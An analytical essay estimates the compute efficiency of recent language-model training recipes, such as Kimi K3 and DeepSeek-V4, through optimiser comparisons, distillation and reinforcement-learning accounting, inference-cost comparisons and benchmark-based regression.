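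K3's expert layer builds on *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). In a standard sparse model, every expert receives the token's full vector, which has 7,168 numbers in K3. K3 first compresses it to 3,584 numbers for the routed experts. This halves the parameters and FLOP of each routed expert, so 16 of them take about as much compute as eight full-width ones, plus a little for the compression. Elango and colleagues found better accuracy per FLOP and per parameter in tests on models with up to 95 billion parameters, but accuracy per FLOP doesn't translate directly into a compute multiplier. Moonshot's additions to the layer mainly keep training stable and the experts evenly loaded.

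The two measured gains, 1.16 and 1.25, multiply to 1.45, which leaves a factor of 1.7 for everything else. Multiplying them is reasonable because Moonshot also tested Attention Residuals in a 48-billion-parameter model that already used Kimi Delta Attention, and scores improved on every task. Judging by the expert ratios of K2 and K3, greater sparsity explains at most 4 per cent. Most of the remaining factor of 1.7 must come from the compressed experts, the retuned settings and the data, or from changes that reinforce one another.

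The retuning is hard to interpret because some of the new settings might also have improved K2. Neurohive reports that Moonshot searched for new settings because architectural changes alter the best training regime. Any gains that K2 could have shared still count towards K3's advantage over K2 as Moonshot trained it, but crediting them to the architecture would exaggerate its contribution. In one comparison, between two schedules for lowering the learning rate during training, Moonshot searched for the best settings for each schedule separately, because shared settings would have favoured whichever schedule they suited.

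### Muon and poorly tuned baselines

An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors in each training step into changes to the parameters. AdamW, the standard choice for most of the past decade, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It averages recent updates, then rescales the result so that the step is about equally large in every direction rather than dominated by a few.

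In 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW in compute-optimal training (cited in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). Moonshot also used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 3 billion active and 16 billion total parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens (*MuonAll*, 2025). *Kimi K2* explains that Moonshot later used Muon for K2 because of its token efficiency, meaning that it reached better results for the same model size and amount of data. This gain differs from that of sparsity, which reduces the compute needed for training but not the amount of text.

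In separate experiments, *Muon* (2025) found nearly the same multiplier as Moonshot did. The Muon optimiser reached any given loss with 48 to 52 per cent of the FLOP that AdamW needed, and its advantage grew slightly with model size.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the most careful comparison, gives a much lower figure. It compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one, two, four and eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, were about 1.3 times as efficient on small models but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters with the most training data.

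Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. If researchers tune a new optimiser's settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, but run AdamW with settings from an old paper, the gap between the loss curves partly reflects the tuning. Wen and colleagues took a recipe that many earlier studies had used as their AdamW baseline and changed only the learning rate on a 100-million-parameter model. AdamW then trained up to twice as fast, a gain as large as studies had claimed for many new optimisers over AdamW.

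Giving both optimisers identical settings is also unfair. AdamW works best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks parameters towards zero) of about 0.1, whereas Lion, another optimiser, needs about 0.6. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser one setting at a time until no single change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, and extrapolated the settings for the largest models. They also compared only finished runs, because loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

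The amount of training text matters too. In its Muon paper, Moonshot tested only the standard compute-optimal ratio of training text to parameters. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimiser at low ratios, but Kron and Soap overtook it at eight times the standard ratio. K2 and V4-Pro trained on more text than is probably optimal for sparse models, so a result from the standard ratio may not apply to them.

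Even these results depend on the set-up. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues found that two simpler optimisers, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the number of tokens processed before each parameter update. Semenov's team used at most 100,000 tokens per batch in its best-tuned experiments, while Wen's team used at least 400,000, which is closer to the large batches used in large training runs.

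Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly, so their results deserve more weight than the studies that found a factor of 2. But they tested only dense models, and the largest used about 1.4e21 FLOP, less than 1/7,000 of V4-Pro's compute. The decline to 1.1 need not continue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, and their developers are unlikely to have switched to it if it had done worse in their own tests. A multiplier of 1.1 to 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW seems reasonable for V4-Pro, with 2 as an upper limit.

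K2 already used Muon, so only the benefit of K3's refinement, Per-Head Muon, belongs in the factor of 2.5. Per-Head Muon optimises each attention head independently.

### Fewer FLOP and faster FLOP

An improvement that lets a chip perform the same FLOP in less time doesn't change the compute multiplier, but it means the developer can afford more raw compute.

Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles a chip's peak speed without changing the number of operations. Rounding can make the model slightly worse, which would put the effective-compute multiplier a little below 1. In tests for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek found that training with 8-bit numbers kept the loss within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training. On the baseline curve for Attention Residuals, a difference of that size corresponds to less than 5 per cent of compute. The 8-bit format helped DeepSeek save time and money, but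 it doesn't explain why V3 needed fewer FLOP than Llama 3.1 405B.

The 4-bit weights of K3 and V4 have even less to do with pretraining efficiency. Moonshot introduced them, along with 8-bit activations (the network's intermediate results), only at the start of supervised fine-tuning, after pretraining had ended. They reduce the memory needed to run the model and speed up answer generation for reinforcement learning.

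Communication code and other low-level software also affect only speed. Moonshot wrote MoonEP, which duplicates some experts to give every chip the same number of tokens, so no chip waits for an overloaded one. Moonshot also limited how fast the memory in Kimi Delta Attention can fade. This keeps intermediate numbers within the range of a 16-bit format, which lets chips use their fastest circuits for the whole calculation.

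Some changes save FLOP but make each remaining FLOP take longer. Chen and colleagues report that Attention Residuals add about 4 per cent to training time when the layers are spread over many chips, which reduces the FLOP multiplier of 1.25 to about 1.20 in chip time. Muon can lose its whole advantage. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. On training time, however, AdamW led on the language models because the reference implementation of Muon took up more than half of the time. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can keep the overhead below 10 per cent, so the slowdown is mostly a software problem.

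DeepSeek-V4's long-context design saves FLOP only on long texts. DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the FLOP that V3.2 needs to process a token and 10 per cent of the memory to store earlier tokens, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

Those figures are for inference. The saving in training is smaller because most training sequences are much shorter. At 64,000 tokens, V3's full attention layers would use about 1.6 times as much compute as V4-Pro's active parameters. V4's sparse attention uses roughly a sixth as much as the parameters, so total FLOP per token fall by slightly more than half. At 4,000 tokens, full attention would add only about 10 per cent to the parameters' compute, so sparse attention can save little.

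The multiplier therefore depends on the reference recipe. V4's design has a multiplier of about 2 over a recipe that trains on the same 64,000-token sequences with full attention, provided that sparse attention doesn't raise the loss. It has almost no advantage over a recipe that trains only on short passages, and a loss measured on short passages would not reflect V4's better handling of long documents.

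K3 saves compute in a similar way. At 4,096 tokens, replacing most of its full attention layers reduces FLOP per token by only about 3 per cent, so Moonshot's multiplier of 1.16 at about that length must come mostly from lower loss. At 65,536 tokens, the reduction in FLOP alone gives a factor of 1.45. Neurohive reports that pretraining sequences grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the reduction in attention compute could account for part of the unexplained factor of 1.7 if Moonshot's comparison included long sequences.

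### Better training text

Better data lets a model learn more from each token. To isolate the gain, a developer would train the same architecture on two datasets and compare the compute needed to reach a given result. Loss can mislead in this comparison because a model best predicts text like its training data, so a dataset can appear better just because it resembles the validation text. Benchmark scores avoid this problem but can favour a dataset that contains questions similar to the benchmark's.

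Moonshot's K2 experiments give a rare direct comparison between repeating text and rewriting it. A model trained for ten passes over the original text scored 23.8 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites scored 28.9 per cent. The improvement came from varied wording, since the facts and the number of passes were the same. However, the training FLOP count excludes the compute another language model used to write the new versions.

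Comparisons between finished models are less precise. SK Telecom's A.X K2 improves on its predecessor, A.X K1, despite training on 8.2 trillion tokens instead of about 10 trillion. Both models have about 33 billion active parameters, so A.X K2 took about 18 per cent less pretraining compute. This implies a multiplier of at least 1.2 for the new recipe as a whole. SK Telecom changed both the architecture and the choice of text, so better data accounts for only some of the gain.

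Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, seems to show a larger gain. The institute reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model comes close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B after training on roughly 6 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Since the models are the same size, their raw pretraining compute differs by a factor of about 6.

That factor overstates the gain in efficiency, because much of Qwen3's additional compute went into overtraining. If 20 tokens per parameter is optimal, 64 per cent of Olmo 3's compute and 26 per cent of Qwen3's remain after applying the share formula for overtraining. With this correction, Qwen3's compute is only about 2.4 times Olmo 3's. Since Olmo 3 still trails slightly, 2.4 is an upper estimate of the multiplier for Olmo 3's whole recipe. The institute also gave the model its own post-training, which affects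 reasoning scores but is unrelated to the quality of the pretraining text.

The gain from K3's data is even harder to estimate. Moonshot published its method for collecting data but not the datasets, so outsiders can't train K2's architecture on K3's text to separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

### Combining multipliers

Two multipliers can be multiplied when the new recipe in the first comparison is the old recipe in the second. For example, K2's sparsity gives a multiplier of about 6.5 over a dense model, and K3's recipe gives a multiplier of 2.5 over K2's. K3 would therefore have a multiplier of about 16 over a dense model that otherwise used K2's recipe, provided both figures hold at K3's scale.

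Each gain should be counted only once. Moonshot's factor of 2.5 already includes the gain from greater sparsity, so multiplying it by a separate sparsity gain between K2 and K3 would count that gain twice. Adding a factor for Muon would also be wrong, because K2 already used Muon. If Moonshot's ladder compared K2's ratio of tokens to parameters with a better, retuned one, part of the 2.5 is a correction for overtraining, and applying the whole correction again would count that part twice.

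Gains measured against the same older baseline don't necessarily multiply. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* gives multipliers over an ordinary transformer of 1.35 for Attention Residuals and 1.30 for mHC, DeepSeek's redesign of the connections between layers. Their product is 1.76, but the two designs replace the same part of the network, and no experiment in the paper shows that using both would help more than using the better one. Likewise, a factor of 2 from tuning AdamW and a factor of 2 from replacing badly tuned AdamW with Muon don't make 4, since much of the second gain may also come from eliminating the bad tuning.

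Small errors in individual gains also compound. Five independent gains of 1.2 multiply to 2.5, but if each is actually 1.1, the product is only 1.6. A single ladder that compares the complete old and new recipes, as Moonshot's does for K3, avoids this problem and captures any interaction between the changes. However, outsiders can't use it to work out which change would help another model.

Every multiplier also needs the scale at which it was measured. A full statement for Attention Residuals would be "1.25 relative to ordinary residual connections, at equal validation loss, at 4.8e20 FLOP". For Muon it would be "about 1.1 relative to tuned AdamW, at 1.2 billion parameters and 160 tokens per parameter". Moonshot's 2.5 has a reference recipe and a metric, but without the compute range of the ladder, readers cannot tell how far it must be extrapolated to reach K3's 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP.

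## Accounting for distillation, reinforcement learning and inference compute

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with more post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis in which K3 scored 13 per cent and K3.1 Pro 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Both models come from the same pretraining run, so an estimate that counts only pretraining FLOP gives them the same effective compute.

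An estimate of training compute that leaves out reinforcement learning favours whichever model had more of it. If a model learned from another model's answers, the estimate also omits the compute used to train that other model, so the first looks more efficient than it is. A model can also score higher by writing more before it answers, which uses more compute each time it runs but doesn't add to its training compute.

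### A teacher's compute and its student's efficiency

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can learn to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Customers of a proprietary model usually receive only text, so their students learn from written answers. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers "distillation" an inaccurate word for training on text alone, but it is commonly used that way.

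DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several dense models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The scores below are for MATH, GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
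| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much of R1's performance a small distilled model retains depends on the test. The smallest one keeps 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing among four answers gives 25 per cent, its score is not far above chance.

The distillation itself takes very little compute. Ho estimates that it requires about 4 billion tokens of text. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes 6 × 32e9 × 4e9, or 7.7e20 FLOP, and generating the text with R1 takes about 3e20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4e24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. The student also had to be pretrained, which for Qwen2.5 took about 18 trillion tokens. The compute attributed to the student therefore depends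 on which of these steps are counted.

| What the count includes | 32-billion student | 1.5-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on R1's answers | 7.7e20 | 3.6e19 |
| The above and the student's pretraining | 3.5e24 | 1.6e23 |
| All of the above and R1's training | 7.5e24 | 4.2e24 |

The 32-billion-parameter student looks thousands of times more efficient than R1 by the first count, but it took almost twice as much compute by the last. It scored lower than R1 on all three tests.

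Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. An estimate of how much compute a follower needs now that R1 exists can leave out R1's training, but a comparison of recipes has to include it, because the student's recipe doesn't work without a teacher. Effective compute compares recipes, so an estimate for a model trained on a rival's answers should list the rival's compute on a separate line, or at least warn that the multiplier includes it.

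### How large the gain is

Ho compared the distilled Qwen models with models that reached the same scores without a teacher. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and several orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. He distrusts both figures because they differ so much, which suggests that they reflect the choice of test more than any general gain from distillation.

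There is less evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 matched or approached similar models with a sixth of the training tokens, and its recipe included distillation. Ho treats the factor of 6 as an upper limit, and the earlier correction for overtraining reduced it to about 2.4 in terms of compute. His other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, whose speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that test recall of facts.

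From this, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities. Ho is right to be tentative, because one example saves tokens and the other saves parameters, neither saving converts directly into FLOP, and neither example compares the same model trained with and without a teacher.

A several-fold gain would still change most comparisons of recipes. Suppose an open-weight model matches a proprietary one with a sixth of the compute. If distillation from the proprietary model accounted for a factor of 3 of that sixfold difference, the open-weight developer's own recipe is only twice as efficient.

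### Anthropic's accusation and the case of Kimi K3

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from interactions with Claude, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, thinks that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. It would add very little to a compute estimate, because training a model with K3's active parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6e22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the lowest estimate for K3's pretraining.

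Anthropic made the accusation before K3 came out, so it is not evidence of how Moonshot trained that model. The evidence on K3 is indirect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly explains some of K3's performance, but clearly nowhere near all of it. The Decoder's *moonshot ai releases kimi k3 open weights and infrastructure* points to K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics as a possible sign of distillation. Distillation could plausibly explain the cybersecurity results because Claude Fable 5 refuses many such tasks, so a model trained on its answers could not learn them.

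But Moonshot may have included few security tasks in K3's training. K3.1 Pro raised the score on CyberGym-E2E-AA, a software-security test, from 58 to 95 per cent, so the pretrained model could evidently learn the skill. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, does not think distillation can account for K3's performance. His opinion carries some weight because the opposite view would suit his employer.

Lambert argues, and Ho repeats, that distillation alone can't produce a model that reasons well in many different environments. A student model that imitates finished answers learns only from the situations its teacher encountered. If an agent makes its own mistake on the fortieth step of a task, it may reach a state that none of the examples cover. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including the bad ones. A developer that starts from a rival's answers therefore still has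 to build the training environments and pay for the trial and error.

### When the teachers are the developer's own

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both depend on another kind of distillation, which uses no outside model. V4's specialist models all started from the same pretrained model. Each went through supervised fine-tuning on examples from its field, then reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

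A single student then learned from all the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teachers only grade them. In K3's version, as Neurohive describes it, the reward for each token is

reward = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

with extreme values cut off. If the teacher would have given a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. For a token to which the teacher gives 0.1 and the student 0.4, it is −1.39. This provides feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often produces one reward for a whole answer.

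K3 had nine teachers, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model that had twelve teachers.

Here the teachers' compute belongs in the developer's own total. Pretraining counts once because all the specialists share it, but each specialist's reinforcement learning adds to the total. Each token of on-policy distillation takes about 10 FLOP per active parameter if teacher and student are the same size: 2 for the student to generate it, 2 for the teacher to score it and 6 to train the student. Moonshot also used specialised models from earlier Kimi generations to produce examples for K3's fine-tuning, so a small part of K2's compute contributed to K3.

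Proprietary developers can also use distillation, and their teacher models may be larger ones that they never release. In that case, a compute estimate for the released model is too low, and outsiders cannot correct it.

### Why 6ND misses reinforcement learning

The D in 6ND is the number of pretraining tokens, and the model writes its reinforcement-learning tokens itself. A better rule for this stage is

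reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T

where G is the number of tokens the model generates and T the number it trains on. If it trains once on everything it generates, the cost is 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. Discarded attempts cost 2. The rule leaves out grading by other models and attention over long texts, which can be a large item in agent tasks.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) quotes a cost of about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning. At DeepSeek's usual $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, only 5 per cent of the chip-hours used to train V3. At V3's training speed, those hours would yield 1.8e23 FLOP. The true number is probably lower, because reinforcement learning involves generating text token by token, which uses chips less efficiently. Adding 1.8e23 to V3's 3.3e24 gives about 3.5e24 FLOP,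 close to Epoch AI's figure of 4e24.

Kimi K2 Thinking, released later in 2025, seems to have used much more. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute exceeds K2's pretraining compute by 1.2e24 FLOP. If all of that went into reinforcement learning, the model would have generated about 4.7 trillion tokens, nearly a third as many as it read in pretraining. Moonshot hasn't published such a total for K3 or K3.1 Pro, nor have the leading proprietary developers for their current models.

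Nesov's estimate of 3e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4.8 is 27 times V4-Pro's 1.1e25. If Anthropic used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and DeepSeek only 40 per cent as much, the ratio rises to 39. If the shares are reversed, it falls to 19. The missing figures therefore have a small effect on the raw compute ratio compared with the uncertainty about Opus's pretraining, though they may matter more for capability.

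### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, on mathematics and science. Epoch AI's guess for o1 is 4e25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1, so DeepSeek's recipe appears to have a compute multiplier of 10.

Epoch AI made the guess by assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent relatively little on post-training. The ratio of 10 therefore compares two pretraining runs and leaves out most of the post-training that made both models reasoning models. It is also very uncertain. If Epoch AI's usual range for speculative figures applies, o1 could have taken between a third and 300 times as much compute as R1.

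Even if the factor of 10 is right, known differences account for much of it. After correcting for sparsity and overtraining, V3's pretraining was equivalent to 1.7e25 to 1.9e25 FLOP of dense training. That leaves a factor of a little over 2 unexplained if GPT-4o was dense, and more if it was sparse too. DeepSeek also benefited from OpenAI's earlier work, which had shown before R1's release that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning works. Neither total includes the failed experiments behind that discovery.

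### What more reinforcement learning did for Kimi K3

K3.1 Pro is a clearer case than R1 because the pretrained model stayed the same. Kimi attributes the improvement to "substantially larger post-training compute" and to joint reinforcement learning over hundreds of domains, but doesn't give a FLOP count. The table combines Artificial Analysis's scores, as Franzen reports them, with results from *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), a set of 321 questions from Japanese finance exams held in 2026.

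| Test | Kind of task | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line work | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | software security | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA | business software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 47% | 52% |
| *JFinBench*, without tools | professional knowledge | 79.9% | 83.4% |
| CritPt | research physics | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 59% | 61% |

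The large gains are all in tasks where the model acts, receives the result and acts again. On tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning it improved by two to five points, and the *JFinBench* difference is only slightly larger than the variation between K3's runs. Post-training therefore has no single compute multiplier, since the multiplier would be very large if measured on command-line work and close to 1 if measured on physics.

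The jump on Terminal-Bench may also exaggerate the change. K3 scored 88.3 per cent on an earlier version, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 13 per cent on version 4.0, which has limited resources and strict grading, could mean that it handled those conditions badly rather than lacked the underlying skill. On Moonshot's own long coding tasks, the score rose only from 56 to 61 per cent.

A gap between developers' models on agent tasks is poor evidence about their pretraining. Moonshot closed much of such a gap in about three months without changing the pretraining run. Scores on knowledge-heavy tests depend more on the pretrained model and are a better match for a 6ND estimate of pretraining compute.

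### Reasoning effort

Most current models have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro has three levels: low, medium and max. Moonshot trained K3 to follow such levels by setting a token budget for each problem and giving a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded it. It began with large budgets and then reduced them to get versions that use fewer tokens.

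Raising the effort setting needs no further training, but an answer with twice as many tokens takes about twice as much compute. Sugiura and colleagues ran their models at the lowest and highest settings available, and every model with an effort setting scored higher and cost more to run at the highest. A developer that reports only maximum-effort results is therefore reporting the combined effect of training and inference compute.

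According to Kimi's model card, all of K3's results come from the "max" setting. DeepSeek's estimate that V4-Pro trails the frontier by three to six months also refers to its maximum-effort mode, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits the results to "the expansion of reasoning tokens". This complicates comparison because models use different numbers of tokens at maximum effort. On *JFinBench*, GPT-6 Astra used 4,800 tokens per question at maximum effort, Claude Fable 5 used 10,900 and K3.1 Pro used 14,300.

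### A fairer protocol

A fair test would run every model at each of its effort settings, with the same tools and on questions newer than its training data, and record tokens, cost and time along with the score. Plotting score against tokens, cost or time gives a curve for each model with several settings. The tester can then compare scores at the same budget, or budgets at the same score, and repeat this at several budgets because the curves may cross. A model with one setting gives only a point, which the tester can compare with the other curves at that budget.

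The choice of budget unit affects the comparison. FLOP per task would be best, but outsiders can calculate it only for open-weight models. Tokens are easy to count but not equivalent across models, because one token from K3 takes about twice as many FLOP as one from V4-Pro, and tokenizers differ in how they split the same text. Dollar prices put all models on one scale but reflect profit margins and discounts.

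Comparing models by dollar cost can be misleading. K3 and K3.1 Pro have the same architecture, but the cost of a *JFinBench* question fell by 43 per cent from K3 to K3.1 Pro, from $0.253 to $0.145. K3.1 Pro used 14 per cent fewer tokens, and Moonshot had cut its prices by a third. Together these changes account for the whole reduction (0.86 × 0.67 ≈ 0.57), and most of it came from the price cut. Testers should therefore report both tokens and cost, and trust a conclusion more if it holds for both.

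### What comparisons by tokens and cost show

Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Taboga lists the total costs for the whole index in mid-2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the cost per task.

| Model | Whole index | Per task | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 | – | $50 |
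| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,753 | $1.80 | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 | $1.04 | $30 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 | $0.94 | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 | $0.32 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | $0.04 | – |

K3 is 29 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol in total but only 10 per cent cheaper per task. The two cost columns give different ratios because the cost per task is a weighted average.

K3 and Opus 4.8 had similar scores, so they come closest to a comparison at equal capability. K3's total cost was 35 per cent lower, but its input and output prices are both 40 per cent lower than Opus's. K3 must therefore have used slightly more tokens, about 8 per cent more if both models had the same mix of input and output. By the same calculation, K3 used about 44 per cent more tokens than Claude Fable 5, and it also scored lower. These figures are rough because they ignore discounts for repeated input. They suggest that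 K3's lower cost came from its prices, and that it came close to the best models partly by giving longer answers.

*JFinBench* suggests the same more strongly. K3.1 Pro used three times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and scored ten points lower. The gap would presumably be wider at equal token counts, since less effort lowers the score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash outscored every open-weight model even at low effort, and at its highest setting it cost a sixth as much per question as K3.1 Pro. Most errors came from missing knowledge, which longer reasoning does little to fix. When the models had a terminal and web access, the gap between the best proprietary and the best open-weight model shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4.

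Coding results favour K3. On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, K3 at high effort matched Opus 4.8 at maximum effort for about a third of the price. Comparing costs at equal scores is the right approach, but the benchmark is Moonshot's own. K3.1 Pro has since come within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 on a newer version of the Intelligence Index, at a cost per task 2.8 times lower, according to a Korean article by Song (2026). Its list prices are half of Opus 5.5's, which accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 1.4 must come from fewer billed tokens or a cheaper mix of them, even though Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* rates the model as very verbose, with 150 million output tokens against a median of 87 million.

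The number of tokens a model uses also changes with the task. On the Intelligence Index, K3 used 21 per cent fewer output tokens than its predecessor, K2.6. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis found that it used nearly three times as many, 120,000 per task against 42,000. It also took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5. A correction for inference compute that a tester works out on short questions will therefore be wrong for agents.

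## Inferring compute efficiency from benchmark scores

Multiplying the gains from sparsity, optimisers, architecture and data gives one estimate of a training recipe's compute efficiency. Another method is to estimate how much compute the reference recipe would need to match a model's benchmark score, then divide that by the compute the model used. The resulting multiplier includes the effects of everything that raised the score, even distillation and training text that resembles the test, and this method can't separate them.

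The method needs a curve that relates scores to compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits one to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of its data come from a public leaderboard of open models. It calculates compute with the 6ND rule and measures capability by MMLU-Pro scores, corrected for random guessing.

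### Converting a score into a multiplier

Scores can't go above 100 per cent, so they don't rise in a straight line with compute. Mertens and colleagues therefore converted each score y into log-odds, the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y), which has no upper limit. They then fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect is the progress that all developers share, the developer effect is how much better or worse one company's models are than their compute and date predict, and the model effect is the remainder. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which raises a benchmark score from 50 to 69 per cent or from 80 to 90 per cent.

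Suppose models A and B used the same compute, and A scores 70 per cent and B 60. Their log-odds are 0.847 and 0.405, a difference of 0.442. Multiplying compute by M adds 0.789 × log₁₀(M), so log₁₀(M) is 0.442/0.789, or 0.56, and M is 3.6. B's recipe would need 3.6 times as much compute to match A. If the two models used different amounts of compute, the formula becomes

multiplier of A over B = (B's compute / A's compute) × 10^(difference in log-odds / 0.789)

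The percentages have to be corrected for guessing first. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so the correction lowers published scores of 70 and 60 to 67 and 56 and raises the multiplier to 3.9.

A ten-point gap in benchmark score implies a much larger difference in compute efficiency near the top of the scale than in the middle. At equal compute, scores of 90 and 80 per cent imply an efficiency multiplier of nearly 11. Even a one-point gap, between 90 and 91 per cent, implies a multiplier of 1.4, so a few wrongly marked questions or a different prompt can look like a large gain in efficiency.

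The multiplier depends just as much on the slope, which is 0.789 for all the models, 1.096 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.467 for the larger half. For a score of 70 per cent against 60 per cent, these slopes give multipliers of 3.6, 2.5 and 8.8 respectively. The lowest slope comes from models closer in size to V4-Pro and K3, but it also relies most on guesses about compute. Errors in the compute figures tend to flatten a fitted slope, which makes the multiplier larger for the same difference in scores.

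### What the regression found

The same conversion turns each effect into a compute multiplier. The period effect for the last nine months of the data is 0.692 relative to the first year, and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, so matching a given score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute as in late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, which makes the shared gain roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the effect for the period in between is 0.702, so the regression puts the whole gain between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. AI research is unlikely to have progressed that way, which suggests that the annual rate depends heavily on which models happened to be on the leaderboard.

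Compute efficiency varies more between developers than between periods. Relative to small developers, the multiplier is 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft, which released small models trained on carefully chosen text. Even among models from one developer, after adjusting for date and compute, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set, that ratio is 186, and the shared gain is 11 instead of 7.5. Some of the spread must come from specialisation and from errors in the compute figures. A multiplier calculated from one model is therefore weak evidence of how efficient the developer's usual training methods are.

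Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and 47 per cent remains unexplained. But at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. They compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between developers 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for its compute.

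This depends on a figure of 10^27.6, or 4e27, FLOP for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not disclosed the number, and Mertens and colleagues took their estimates for large proprietary models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The figure is three times Nesov's estimate for Claude Mythos 5, a model released more than a year later. If it is ten times too high, compute still contributed 2.1 of the 2.5, so even an error that large would not change the conclusion.

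### Active or total parameters

The team also repeated the analysis without the estimates for proprietary models. This made DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the last period, and the team still found that compute was the largest contributor. But this result depends on how the team counted V3's parameters.

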